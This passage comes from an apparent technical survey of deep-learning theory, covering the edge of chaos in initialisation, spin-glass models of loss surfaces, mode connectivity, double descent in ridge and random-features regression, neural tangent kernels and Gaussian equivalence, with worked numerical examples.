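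A further experiment used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units during training. Two copies of the same input pass through different sets of units and come out different, so no choice of variances preserves similarity perfectly. The theory therefore predicts that ξ is finite for every choice of variances, even though the size of the gradients can remain stable. In the experiment, switching off just 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. This was strong evidence that the loss of similarity between inputs, and not just the size of the gradients, limits trainable depth.

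These experiments examined whether a network can fit its training data. The fully connected networks reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 55% test accuracy, and the theory does not address that gap.

### Ten thousand layers

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the calculation to convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. The boundary between order and chaos is the same as before if each position has many units.

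Very deep networks can be hard to train even at the boundary. The condition χ = 1 fixes only the average amount by which a layer stretches a small difference. Gaussian weights stretch some directions and shrink others, and this unevenness compounds over thousands of layers. Orthogonal weights preserve the length of every vector. On MNIST, a 4,000-layer network with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 training steps, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000.

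A second problem was that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the networks got deeper. Kernels with equal variance at every point average neighbouring positions, so most of the spatial detail is lost after many layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore set the initial weights to zero except at the centre of each kernel, where they made them orthogonal. Networks of 10,000 layers then reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. They had no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals during training. Until then, networks of even a thousand layers had depended on such techniques.

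The extra depth did not improve test accuracy, which levelled off somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer version that kept the images at a higher resolution reached almost 90% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues inferred that residual connections and batch normalisation probably improve what a network learns, as well as making it easier to train.

### What survives in current practice

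The value of 2 for ReLU networks is still a standard option in deep-learning software. Kaiming He and co-workers proposed it in 2015, before the work on chaos, by requiring that the signal keep its size. The later theory extended this reasoning to other activation functions and predicted how much a wrong value harms performance at a given depth. Most large networks now have residual connections and some form of normalisation, so the exact value matters less.

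Width-scaling rules such as μP, the maximal update parametrisation, cover both the random initial weights and the training steps that follow. They specify how each layer's initial weights and learning rate should change with width, so that one training step changes the hidden activations by a similar amount in narrow and wide networks. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues count this transfer among the ways theory already helps practitioners. The infinite-width limit also leads to the neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training.

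Real networks have finite width, and *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, November 2026) calculates the resulting correction. With finitely many units, the factor by which a layer stretches a difference varies randomly around χ. A few networks in which the difference grows unusually large raise the average, so in most networks the difference shrinks even when χ = 1. For ReLU networks at σ_w² = 2, Caesar's formula implies that the typical squared difference after 100 layers is 78% of its original size if the layers have 1,000 units, but only 2% if they have 64.

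A slightly larger weight variance corrects this. In tanh networks of width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output fell to 8% of its original value at the infinite-width boundary, but only to 83% at the corrected one. Starting from the corrected value also gave higher accuracy than the standard initialization rules on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, slightly in shallow networks and by a large margin in deep ones.

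### The loss surface as a spin glass

A network that starts with gradients that neither vanish nor explode could still get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss, even though much lower losses are possible elsewhere. However, researchers had noticed that large networks reach similar losses from different random starting weights.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, explained this by relating the loss to the energy of a spin glass. A ReLU unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so the output of a network without biases is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each active path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the way. If there are H layers of weights, every term is a product of H weights. With several simplifications, the loss becomes, apart from constants,

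Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_H},

where the sum covers every choice of H weights from a set of Λ, and each X is an independent Gaussian number. This is the energy of a well-studied spin glass, with weights in place of spins.

The simplifications are severe:

| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Each path has its own independent Gaussian input | All paths that start at one pixel share its value |
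| Chance alone decides which paths are active | The input and the weights decide |
| A few distinct weights could replace all the others | Compression experiments give this some support |
| Those weights occur equally often in every combination | Nothing in training ensures this |
| The sum of the squared weights is fixed | Training can change it |

With 10 × 10 pixel images and 500 hidden units, a network has 50,000 paths to a single output. The model treats the inputs to these paths as 50,000 independent numbers, although the image supplies only 100. The labels also drop out of the calculation, because multiplying a symmetric random number by +1 or −1 does not change its distribution, so the model gives the same landscape for real labels as for random ones.

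Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of this spin glass, where the gradient is zero. At high energy, practically all of them are saddle points, from which the energy decreases in many directions. The local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest energy, and the chance of finding one outside it falls exponentially with Λ. For H = 3, the top of the band is only about 1.5% above the lowest energy. If the loss of a real network has the same structure, poor local minima are extremely rare and training should end at a good minimum. Reaching the lowest point would take exponentially long, because the barriers between minima grow with Λ.

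To test the analogy, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes on scaled-down MNIST images. The final test losses went from widely spread to tightly clustered as the networks grew, and simulated spin glasses behaved similarly. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so finding the lowest training loss was less useful in larger networks.

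This support is weaker than it appears, because the networks had one hidden layer, which corresponds to H = 2. The formula is then quadratic, and a quadratic function on a sphere has no poor local minima at any size, yet the small networks ended at poor solutions. Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the analogy to networks with residual connections, and *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction to ReLU units. Neither extension resolves the problem that the paths of a real network are not independent.

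### Connected minima

In the spin glass, high barriers separate the minima. Two groups tested in 2018 whether this is also true of trained networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the same network twice from different initial weights and moved its weights in a straight line from one solution to the other. Halfway along, the test error of one image classifier on CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so there appeared to be a barrier between the solutions.

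They then allowed the line one bend. Their method repeatedly picks a random point on the bent path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves the bend to lower the loss. The training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the resulting paths, a property called mode connectivity.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a technique from chemistry, which treats the path as a chain of points and pushes each one downhill at right angles to the chain. The endpoints were different solutions, since each misclassified at most 70% of the images that the other misclassified. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found many-dimensional regions of low loss that join several solutions. *Neural network optimization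 strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) again found low-loss paths between trained networks.

These searches cannot prove that every pair of solutions is connected. Huang and Deng describe a theorem by Nguyen that comes closer to proving this. It shows that if a network has enough surplus weights and piecewise-linear units such as ReLU, all the weight settings with a loss below any given level form a single connected set. But Draxler and colleagues recall an earlier study in which a small network, with three hidden units, had high barriers between solutions, which vanished when the researchers added more units.

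### Training compared with a glass

*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) compared training with the behaviour of the same type of spin glass after sudden cooling. Both slow down as they run, taking longer and longer to change by a given amount. In both cases the slowing comes from the growing number of nearly flat directions, not from climbing over barriers. A network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, which should have no barriers, slowed down like the others.

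The spin glass stays near the top of its band of minima and continues to age, but the networks eventually reached a training loss close to zero, stopped ageing, and drifted along the bottom of the landscape. When the researchers reduced the number of hidden units from 10,000 to ten, the loss stayed well above zero and the weights moved as if trapped in a valley, much as in a glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates networks with too few weights from those with more than enough.

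Later evidence for glassy behaviour in small networks is mixed. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained about 10,000 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial thermal noise. On MNIST, the training loss could reach zero once there were about 0.18 weights per example. Ageing appeared at low temperatures, but the weights did not show the temporary trapping seen in particles of an ordinary glass on either side of this threshold.

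The spin-glass picture's main prediction was right, since large networks rarely end at poor local minima. Gabrié and colleagues also describe numerical work in which Dauphin and co-workers found that high-error critical points in real networks were typically saddle points, as in the model. The model correctly suggests that training can slow down without barriers, and it may be a fair guide to networks that are too small for their data. But its explanation of why large networks succeed is probably wrong, because their good solutions lie in connected regions at the bottom of the landscape, not in separate minima slightly above it.

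### Why only one model could be tested directly

Signal propagation theory assumes that a network's weights are random. This is true of an untrained network, even when its inputs are photographs, because an engineer chooses the distribution of the initial weights. The remaining approximation, infinite width, improves as the layers get wider, and Caesar could calculate the error. The theory also gives a number, χ, that an experimenter can set in advance. Schoenholz and colleagues could vary χ, predict the depth at which training would fail, and test the prediction within a few thousand training steps.

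No network, however large, can meet the assumptions of the spin-glass model, because paths through a network necessarily share inputs and weights. The model's size, Λ, also has no clear counterpart in a real network. The network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output has 50,500 weights, but Λ is the square root of its 50,000 paths, or about 224. Choromanska and colleagues had to fit a scaling curve to their measurements to compare losses across network sizes, so the experiment could confirm the general shape of the results but not a predicted value.

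A landscape with no poor minima would also produce that shape, because it would lead large networks to similar losses from different starts. Unlike that landscape, the spin glass has barriers between solutions, and training on it stops above the lowest loss. Experiments with large networks contradicted both predictions.

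## Regression on random features and double descent

Large networks can often reach zero training error. Statisticians traditionally treated this as a warning, because a network that fits every label also fits the wrong ones. The textbook curve of test error against model size is U-shaped. The error falls at first because a larger model can represent more of the true rule, then rises because the model starts to fit noise.

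As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks predict, up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit all its training labels exactly. In regression, this happens when the number of parameters p equals the number of examples n. The test error peaks there, but it often falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its first minimum. Belkin and co-workers named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). The same peak appears in linear regression, where theorists can calculate the whole error curve, although double descent at first seemed to be a puzzle specific to deep learning.

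### Least squares near the threshold

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) covers the simplest case. Each example has p independent random inputs with mean zero and variance one. Its label is the teacher's weighted sum of these inputs plus noise of variance σ². The teacher's squared weights add up to r², which is also the variance of the noiseless labels.

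The student's weights minimize the squared training error. If p is larger than n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the student uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the same solution, because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights.

The excess error is the mean squared difference between the student's prediction and the teacher's noiseless output. In the high-dimensional limit, with γ = p/n, it is

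σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ is below 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ is above 1.

For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, this gives:

| Parameters per example (γ) | Error from missing part of the teacher | Error from fitting noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A student that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1. Between γ = 0.8 and γ ≈ 1.33, the trained student's excess error is higher than that.

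The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. The singular values of the table of training inputs measure how much the inputs vary along each direction. For Gaussian inputs, the smallest nonzero singular value, divided by √n, is close to |1 − √γ|, which is 0.29 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.05 at γ = 0.9. If the inputs vary by only 0.05 along some direction, it takes a weight of 20 to change the student's output by 1, so the student fits a small amount of label noise with a large weight. New inputs vary as much along this direction as along any other, so the large weight produces large errors on them.

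Beyond the threshold, the smallest nonzero singular value grows again, reaching 0.41 at γ = 2. The student can spread the same noise over more weights, so each weight is smaller and the noise adds less error. But the training inputs now span only n of the p directions, so the minimum-norm solution captures on average only a fraction n/p of the teacher's squared length.

### Why bigger is not better in this model

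The error in the table is lowest at the smallest size. In this model, each parameter is tied to an input, so a larger student also has to learn a teacher with more weights. Holding p fixed and varying the amount of data is more natural. With 1,000 parameters, the error is 0.75 for 500 examples, rises to 2.59 for 909 and falls to 0.25 for 2,000, so adding data can increase the student's error.

Hastie and colleagues examined two settings in which large models can outperform small ones. In the first, the model receives only some of the inputs that determine the label, and the unseen inputs act as noise. Including more of these inputs can make the error lowest at a model size above the interpolation threshold, although the error eventually rises again. In the second, the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each additional input gives more information about those variables,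 and the error can keep falling however large the model becomes.

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, separated the number of parameters from the input dimension in a model closer to a neural network. Their student is a two-layer network,

f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(θⱼ·x/√d),

with d inputs and p hidden units, called random features. The hidden weights θⱼ are random and stay frozen, and training changes only the p output weights aⱼ. The theorist can now make the student larger without changing the task. Mei and Montanari proved an exact formula for the test error when p, n and d grow in proportion.

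For a linear teacher with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25 as before, ReLU units and three examples per input dimension, their formula gives an error of 0.87 at p/n = 0.5. The error rises to 3.88 at 0.9 and 4.06 at 1.1, then falls to 0.50 at 2, 0.15 at 10 and 0.11 in the limit of very many features. The best size below the threshold has an error of about 0.80, so large models do clearly better here even though the student sees all the inputs.

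The error also peaks when the labels contain no noise. At p/n = 0.9, it would still be 1.63 with clean labels. The peak remains because a ReLU unit is not linear. For a random input, about 73% of the variance in its output is proportional to its weighted sum, and the rest behaves like independent noise. Mei and Montanari showed that a model with Gaussian features built from these two parts has the same test error. *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features* (Kanazawa, 2026) proved a related result for the spectra of complex-valued features.

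The noise-like part is harmful near the threshold but useful in very wide networks. It increases each example's similarity to itself without making different examples more alike. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, has the same effect on these similarities, so a wide network has some built-in regularisation. An additional penalty helps only if the signal-to-noise ratio, r²/σ², is below a critical value. This value is the linear part of the unit's variance divided by the noise-like part, about 2.75 for ReLU. Above it, the built-in regularisation is enough and the best penalty is zero. The running example has a ratio of 4, so a very wide student does best by fitting its noisy training labels almost exactly.

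However, this student learns only the linear part of its teacher. Mei and Montanari showed that any nonlinear part acts as extra noise when p and n are proportional to d. In the example, ordinary least squares on the d raw inputs would have an error of 0.125, hardly worse than the 0.11 of the infinitely wide network. The model explains why a larger random-feature network can beat a smaller one, but gives little reason to use one instead of a linear fit.

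### A formula for any covariance

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along direction i, and let vᵢ² be the variance that this direction contributes to the noiseless label. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared training errors plus δ times the sum of squared weights. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, wrote its average test error in an especially readable form. The first step is to find the number κ that solves

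n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

This number is the effective ridge. The share of direction i that the student learns is

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

and the excess error is

E₀ [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²] − σ², where E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).

The student learns almost all of a direction whose variance is far above κ and almost nothing of one whose variance is far below it. The sum in square brackets adds up the parts of the teacher that the student doesn't learn and the label noise, with equal weight. The factor E₀, which is always above 1, measures how much these errors grow because the student fits them as if they were signal in its particular training set.

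The equation for κ constrains the sum of the shares Lᵢ. With δ = 0 and at least as many directions as examples, the sum is exactly n, the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this for any finite data set by noting that a perfect fit to n examples projects the teacher onto n dimensions. A positive ridge lowers the sum below n. For the rest of the derivation, they assumed that Gaussian features could replace the real ones. They then argued that removing one direction among many hardly affects the others, so the same κ must apply to all directions, and the constraint on the sum determines its value.

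κ is larger than the ridge the student actually uses because the data are finite. If Σ is the true covariance matrix of the inputs and S is the covariance measured on the training set, then in large systems

S(S + δ/n)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κ)⁻¹.

Mathematicians call the right side a deterministic equivalent because, unlike the left side, it is not random. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) defines ≃ to mean that when both matrices are multiplied by any bounded matrix M, the ratio of their traces tends to 1. The individual entries need not agree. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe the change from δ/n to κ as renormalisation, the physicists' term for absorbing random fluctuations into a changed constant.

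The earlier results follow directly. If all p variances are 1, δ = 0 and p = 2n, then the budget equation gives κ = 1. The student learns half of every direction, E₀ is 2, and the excess error is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) − 0.25 = 0.75, which matches the table. If p < n, then as the ridge goes to zero, κ also goes to zero, the student learns every direction fully, and E₀ = 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as p approaches n.

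Extra parameters can help when directions have unequal variances. Suppose there are 100 examples, and the teacher depends equally on 50 directions of variance 1, again with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Least squares on these 50 directions has an excess error of 0.25. Adding 50 irrelevant directions of variance 0.01 brings p up to n, and the error diverges. With 1,000 irrelevant directions, however, κ rises to about 0.165. The student then learns 86% of each useful direction and 6% of each irrelevant one, and its excess error is 0.20. This student has 1,050 parameters and fits every noisy label exactly, yet it has a lower error than the student trained on only the 50 useful directions. The irrelevant directions absorb much of the noise, and each contributes little to a prediction.

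A peak occurs only when almost all of the budget goes to n directions, which happens when the variances drop sharply after the n-th. Variances that decline smoothly produce no peak. Several sharp drops can produce several peaks. Atanasov and colleagues give an example with 10 directions of variance 1, 100 of variance 0.01 and 10,000 of variance 0.00001. The labels in this example are noiseless, but the weaker directions that the student cannot yet learn have the same effect as noise.

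The formula for the test error depends on the true covariance and the teacher, which are unknown in practice, but the training error depends on the same unknown quantities. For a positive ridge, the total error on fresh noisy labels is approximately the training error multiplied by (nκ/δ)², and κ can be estimated from the training inputs alone. Statisticians have used this estimate, called generalised cross-validation, since the 1970s.

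### How a wide network becomes a kernel

These results also apply to a fully trained network in the lazy regime, where the output is nearly linear in the changes to the initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. It depends on the input but stays fixed during training, so the network performs linear regression with one random feature per weight.

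Only the similarity between the features of two inputs affects the prediction. This similarity is the neural tangent kernel, introduced by Jacot and co-workers in 2018:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

For a two-layer network f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)/√m with m hidden units, the kernel has two parts. The derivatives with respect to the output weights give the average of φ(wⱼ·x) φ(wⱼ·x′) over the units, which is the similarity in a random-feature model. The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights add the average of aⱼ² φ′(wⱼ·x) φ′(wⱼ·x′), multiplied by x·x′. Both are averages over independent random units, so as m grows they converge to values that do not depend on the random draw of the weights.

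In a wide network, the kernel also barely changes during training. Each weight needs to move only about 1/√m, because the small effects of many units add up to a change of normal size in the output, so each unit's features stay almost the same. With squared error and small steps, gradient descent then leads to kernel regression, in which the change in the output for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with weights that make the network fit every training label. The formula for the excess error still holds if we replace directions in input space with the kernel's eigenfunctions, a set of uncorrelated functions, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalue of the i-th eigenfunction.

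Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared these predictions with real networks, most of which had four hidden layers of 500 units. Predicted and measured errors agreed well on artificial tasks and simple image tasks, and in one experiment the agreement persisted at widths as small as 20. On a toy problem with ten possible inputs, the learned shares of the ten eigenfunctions added up almost exactly to the number of training examples, as the budget requires.

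The same budget implies that the kernel of a fully connected network learns parity poorly. The parity of d binary inputs is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones is even or odd. The kernel treats all rotations of the input alike, and when d is odd, it learns parity least well among a family of 2ᵈ⁻¹ functions. These functions share a budget of n, so parity gets a share of at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹. With 21 inputs and 100,000 examples, this is less than 10%, and the squared error is at least 82% of the error from always guessing zero.

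The kernel leaves out feature learning, but lazy training may still describe some later stages of training well. In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear in the weights.

### Regularisation removes the peak

A well-chosen ridge makes the peak disappear. In the model with equal variances, the best penalty is δ = pσ²/r², which reduces the error at γ = 1.1 from 2.59 to 0.43. With this penalty, the error rises steadily with γ, from 0.18 at γ = 0.5 to 0.92 at γ = 10. In Mei and Montanari's model, where the task does not change with p, the error with the best ridge falls steadily as features are added. So the peak is a fault of the fitting method and can be avoided at any model size. Hastie and colleagues proved that, in large systems, cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on examples left out of the fit, finds a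 penalty as good as the best one.

Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge penalty. Training fits high-variance directions quickly and low-variance ones slowly, so a short run barely fits the low-variance directions that cause the peak. The corresponding penalty is about n/t, where t is a suitably scaled training time.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues used this correspondence to explain an observation by Nakkiran and co-workers. Networks trained for the same number of steps on large and small data sets had similar test errors until those trained on the smaller set began to fit it perfectly. In the formula, κ is close to 1/t early in training, whatever the number of examples. Later, the amount of data determines κ, and more training makes little difference.

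### Peaks in real networks

The clearest measured peaks in test error come from models that closely match the theory. Belkin and co-workers trained only the output weights of a network with random cosine features on 10,000 MNIST images. The test error peaked at 10,000 features, and they attributed the second descent to a preference for solutions with small weights.

*Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment that directly tests this explanation, using random ReLU features and 3,000 MNIST images. The student took the solution nearest to a random point at a chosen distance from zero, instead of the solution nearest to zero. As that distance grew, the large models performed worse and the curve approached the textbook one, so the extra parameters helped only in combination with small weights.

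The evidence for fully trained networks is less clear. Belkin and co-workers also reported double descent in small networks on MNIST, but they initialised the networks differently below and above a certain size. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out that the second descent begins exactly where the initialisation changes, so it may be unrelated to the threshold. The same paper did find double descent on CIFAR-10 with one initialisation for all sizes.

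Nakkiran and co-workers extended the case to larger networks. The number of parameters does not determine where a deep network's threshold lies, so they defined the effective complexity of a training procedure. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) explains this as the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit with almost no training error. They proposed that the test error may peak when this number is close to n. A network can cross this point by growing or by training for longer, so the test error can also peak during the training of a network of fixed size. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reviews their experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with residual connections. They made 15% of the training labels wrong and trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. More label noise should make the peak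 higher, as in the formula.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters a network effectively uses on new inputs and found that larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 do not necessarily learn more complex functions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise argues that the effective dimension falls after the peak, and shows double descent in a ResNet-18 and a linear model side by side. The solvable model has a similar quantity, Σ Lᵢ². With 1,000 examples, equal variances and no ridge, it is 900 for 900 parameters, 500 for 2,000 and 100 for 10,000. By this measure, the model becomes less complex as parameters are added past the peak, so the second descent is not surprising.

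Practitioners rarely see the peak today. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is not expected with early stopping and similar regularisation, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a related effect, in which more data makes a network worse, occurred only in medium-sized networks trained for a large fixed number of passes, and vanished with early stopping. A practitioner is most likely to see a peak after training a medium-sized network on noisy labels for a very long time without regularisation.

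## When Gaussian inputs can stand in for real data

The error formulas for ridge regression and random features assume that the features behave like Gaussian variables. Images are far from Gaussian. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are completely black, and random noise with the same covariance as a set of photographs looks nothing like a photograph. Even so, the formulas often predict the errors of models trained on images.

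Gaussian inputs can stand in for real data when the student is linear, because its prediction depends on the features only through a weighted sum. A sum of many weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian even if the individual terms are not, just as the number of heads in many coin tosses follows a bell curve. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so if the weighted sums are Gaussian, the real features give the same errors as Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance. This Gaussian equivalence can fail when a few non-Gaussian features dominate the sum.

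### Replacing a nonlinearity with noise

In a random-feature network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum u of the inputs and outputs φ(u). Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers and u has variance one. Theorists then expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials:

φ(u) = c₀ + c₁u + c₂(u² − 1)/√2 + …

When u is Gaussian, these polynomials are uncorrelated with each other. Each coefficient is therefore the average of the product of φ(u) and its polynomial, and the squared coefficients add up to the average of φ(u)².

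For ReLU, the constant c₀ is the average output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The linear coefficient c₁ is 0.50, because ReLU passes on half of a symmetric distribution. The average squared output is also 0.50, which leaves 0.50 − 0.40² − 0.50² ≈ 0.09 for all the higher terms together. Their standard deviation is about 0.30. Gaussian equivalence keeps the constant and the linear part and replaces the remainder with noise of the same size:

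φ(u) → 0.40 + 0.50u + 0.30z.

Here z is a standard Gaussian number, drawn afresh for every unit and every example.

The remainder can be treated as random noise, even though the input determines it exactly, for two reasons. First, the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated. If the weighted sums of two units have correlation ρ, their quadratic terms have correlation ρ². With random weights and 1,000 inputs, ρ is typically about 0.03 and ρ² about 0.001. Second, the student has too little data to use the remainder. A quadratic function of 1,000 inputs has about 500,000 coefficients, and a few thousand examples cannot determine them. In ReLU, the quadratic term supplies about 88% of the remainder's variance, and the higher-degree terms would need even more data.

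The three coefficients account for the split that Mei and Montanari found, in which 73% of a ReLU unit's variance is linear and the rest acts as noise. Any two activation functions with the same three coefficients have the same learning curves. In the extreme case, φ(u) = (u² − 1)/√2 has no constant or linear part, so its Gaussian replacement is pure noise. A student with these features learns nothing about its teacher when n and p grow only in proportion to d.

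### The hidden manifold model

Independent inputs are a poor model of images, whose pixels vary together. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in only about 14 independent ways, although each has 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, the estimate is about 35, out of 3,072 numbers per image. They built artificial data with this property. In their hidden manifold model, each example begins as a list c of D independent Gaussian numbers. A fixed matrix F mixes them into d sums, and a function f bends each sum separately:

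x = f(Fc/√D).

The teacher computes the label from c, but the student receives only x.

If f is the sign function, for example, every input is +1 or −1, which is not Gaussian. The three coefficients of the sign function are 0, 0.80 and 0.60, so in the student's weighted sums each binary input acts like 0.80 times a linear mixture of the hidden numbers, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.60. Goldt and colleagues derived this equivalence for any fixed matrix F, random or not, that meets a balance condition, which requires that the student's weights not line up too closely with the columns of F. A student that put all its weight on one binary input would violate the condition, and its weighted sum would take only two values.

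The equivalence leads to differential equations for a two-layer student that uses each example once. The student's current weights are then independent of the next example, so the weighted sums remain Gaussian at every step. With 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden coordinates and two hidden units in both teacher and student, a single training run closely followed the equations.

The researchers also compared the hidden manifold model with CIFAR-10 by repeating an experiment of Arpit and co-workers. They trained 100 networks with 4,096 hidden units for one pass through the data, each from a different random start, and counted how often the networks classified each training example correctly. The networks classified some CIFAR-10 images correctly nearly every time and others almost never. The hidden manifold data had the same mix of easy and hard examples, but independent Gaussian inputs did not. When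 the researchers shuffled the labels, the difference between examples disappeared in every data set. The comparison shows that structure in the inputs matters, but it did not include correlated Gaussian inputs, so it leaves open whether covariance alone would produce easy and hard examples.

### What mathematicians have proved

Kanazawa traces the history of Gaussian equivalence, which has several versions. The oldest concern the eigenvalues of large matrices. In 2010 El Karoui showed that, for smooth kernels, the matrix of similarities between high-dimensional examples is nearly a linear transformation of the sample covariance matrix, apart from a constant shift and a few extra directions. In 2019 Péché showed that the eigenvalues of a random-feature matrix match those of a linear part plus independent Gaussian noise. Results like these are enough for ridge regression, because its errors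 depend on such matrices, but not for logistic regression and other methods with a different loss.

A weighted sum with fixed, spread-out weights is Gaussian by a version of the central limit theorem. But a trained student's weights depend on the data, so training could produce the unusual weights for which the theorem fails. Hu and Lu proved that this does not happen for random features and a broad class of convex losses. When n, p and d grow in proportion, the training and test errors are the same as for the linear Gaussian model with matching covariance.

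The proof replaces the real examples with Gaussian ones, one at a time. The weights that the student would learn without a given example are independent of that example, so its weighted sum under those weights is nearly Gaussian and has the same mean and variance before and after the swap. Each swap therefore changes the average training loss by much less than 1/n, and all n swaps together have a negligible effect. This method, which goes back to Lindeberg, requires a large input dimension and random features. Neither the method nor the theorem covers photographs passed through a trained network, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments.

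### Ridge regression on real images

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot et al., 2021) extends the Gaussian model to a teacher and a student that use different features of the same input. In general, its error formula needs the covariance of the teacher's features, that of the student's features, and the covariance between the two. Real images come without a teacher, but for ridge regression the paper proves that every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels gives the same predicted error. The error can therefore be computed from the covariance of the student's features, the average squared label, and the average of the label times each feature.

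They measured these quantities on all 70,000 MNIST images and predicted the error of a student that separates odd digits from even ones. The student used raw pixels, random features, or the scattering transform, a fixed set of image filters with 1,953 outputs. In each case, the predicted curve followed the measured average over ten runs, and the formula also predicted where the double-descent peak occurred.

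A second test used learned features. The researchers trained a three-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, to distinguish items worn above the waist from those worn below it. They then removed the last layer and performed ridge regression on the 2,352 remaining outputs. The formula agreed well with the measured squared error for features taken from several stages of training, even though the features had changed a lot. After 200 passes, their covariance matrix had a rank of only 380. The network had already trained on all the images, so these errors don't show how well its features generalise, but the comparison with the formula is still fair.

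In both tests, the prediction became less accurate as the training set approached the full data set. The measured error levelled off above zero, but the predicted error can fall to zero because the Gaussian model's labels come from a teacher that the student can eventually recover.

The success of ridge regression does not require Gaussian outputs. For any fixed weights w, the average squared error is

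E[(y − w·x)²] = E[y²] − 2w·E[yx] + wᵀΣw,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ. Only averages of products of two variables appear. The trained weights depend on the corresponding averages over the training set, and random matrix theory shows that the large-scale behaviour of these is the same for many distributions.

### Features from large networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested this claim about random matrices on larger networks. Their features were the gradients behind the neural tangent kernel, calculated for ResNets of practical size. Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Regression on these features can be fairly accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, its classification error was 19.0%, compared with 15.9% for training all of the network's weights and 33.9% for regression on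 the last layer alone.

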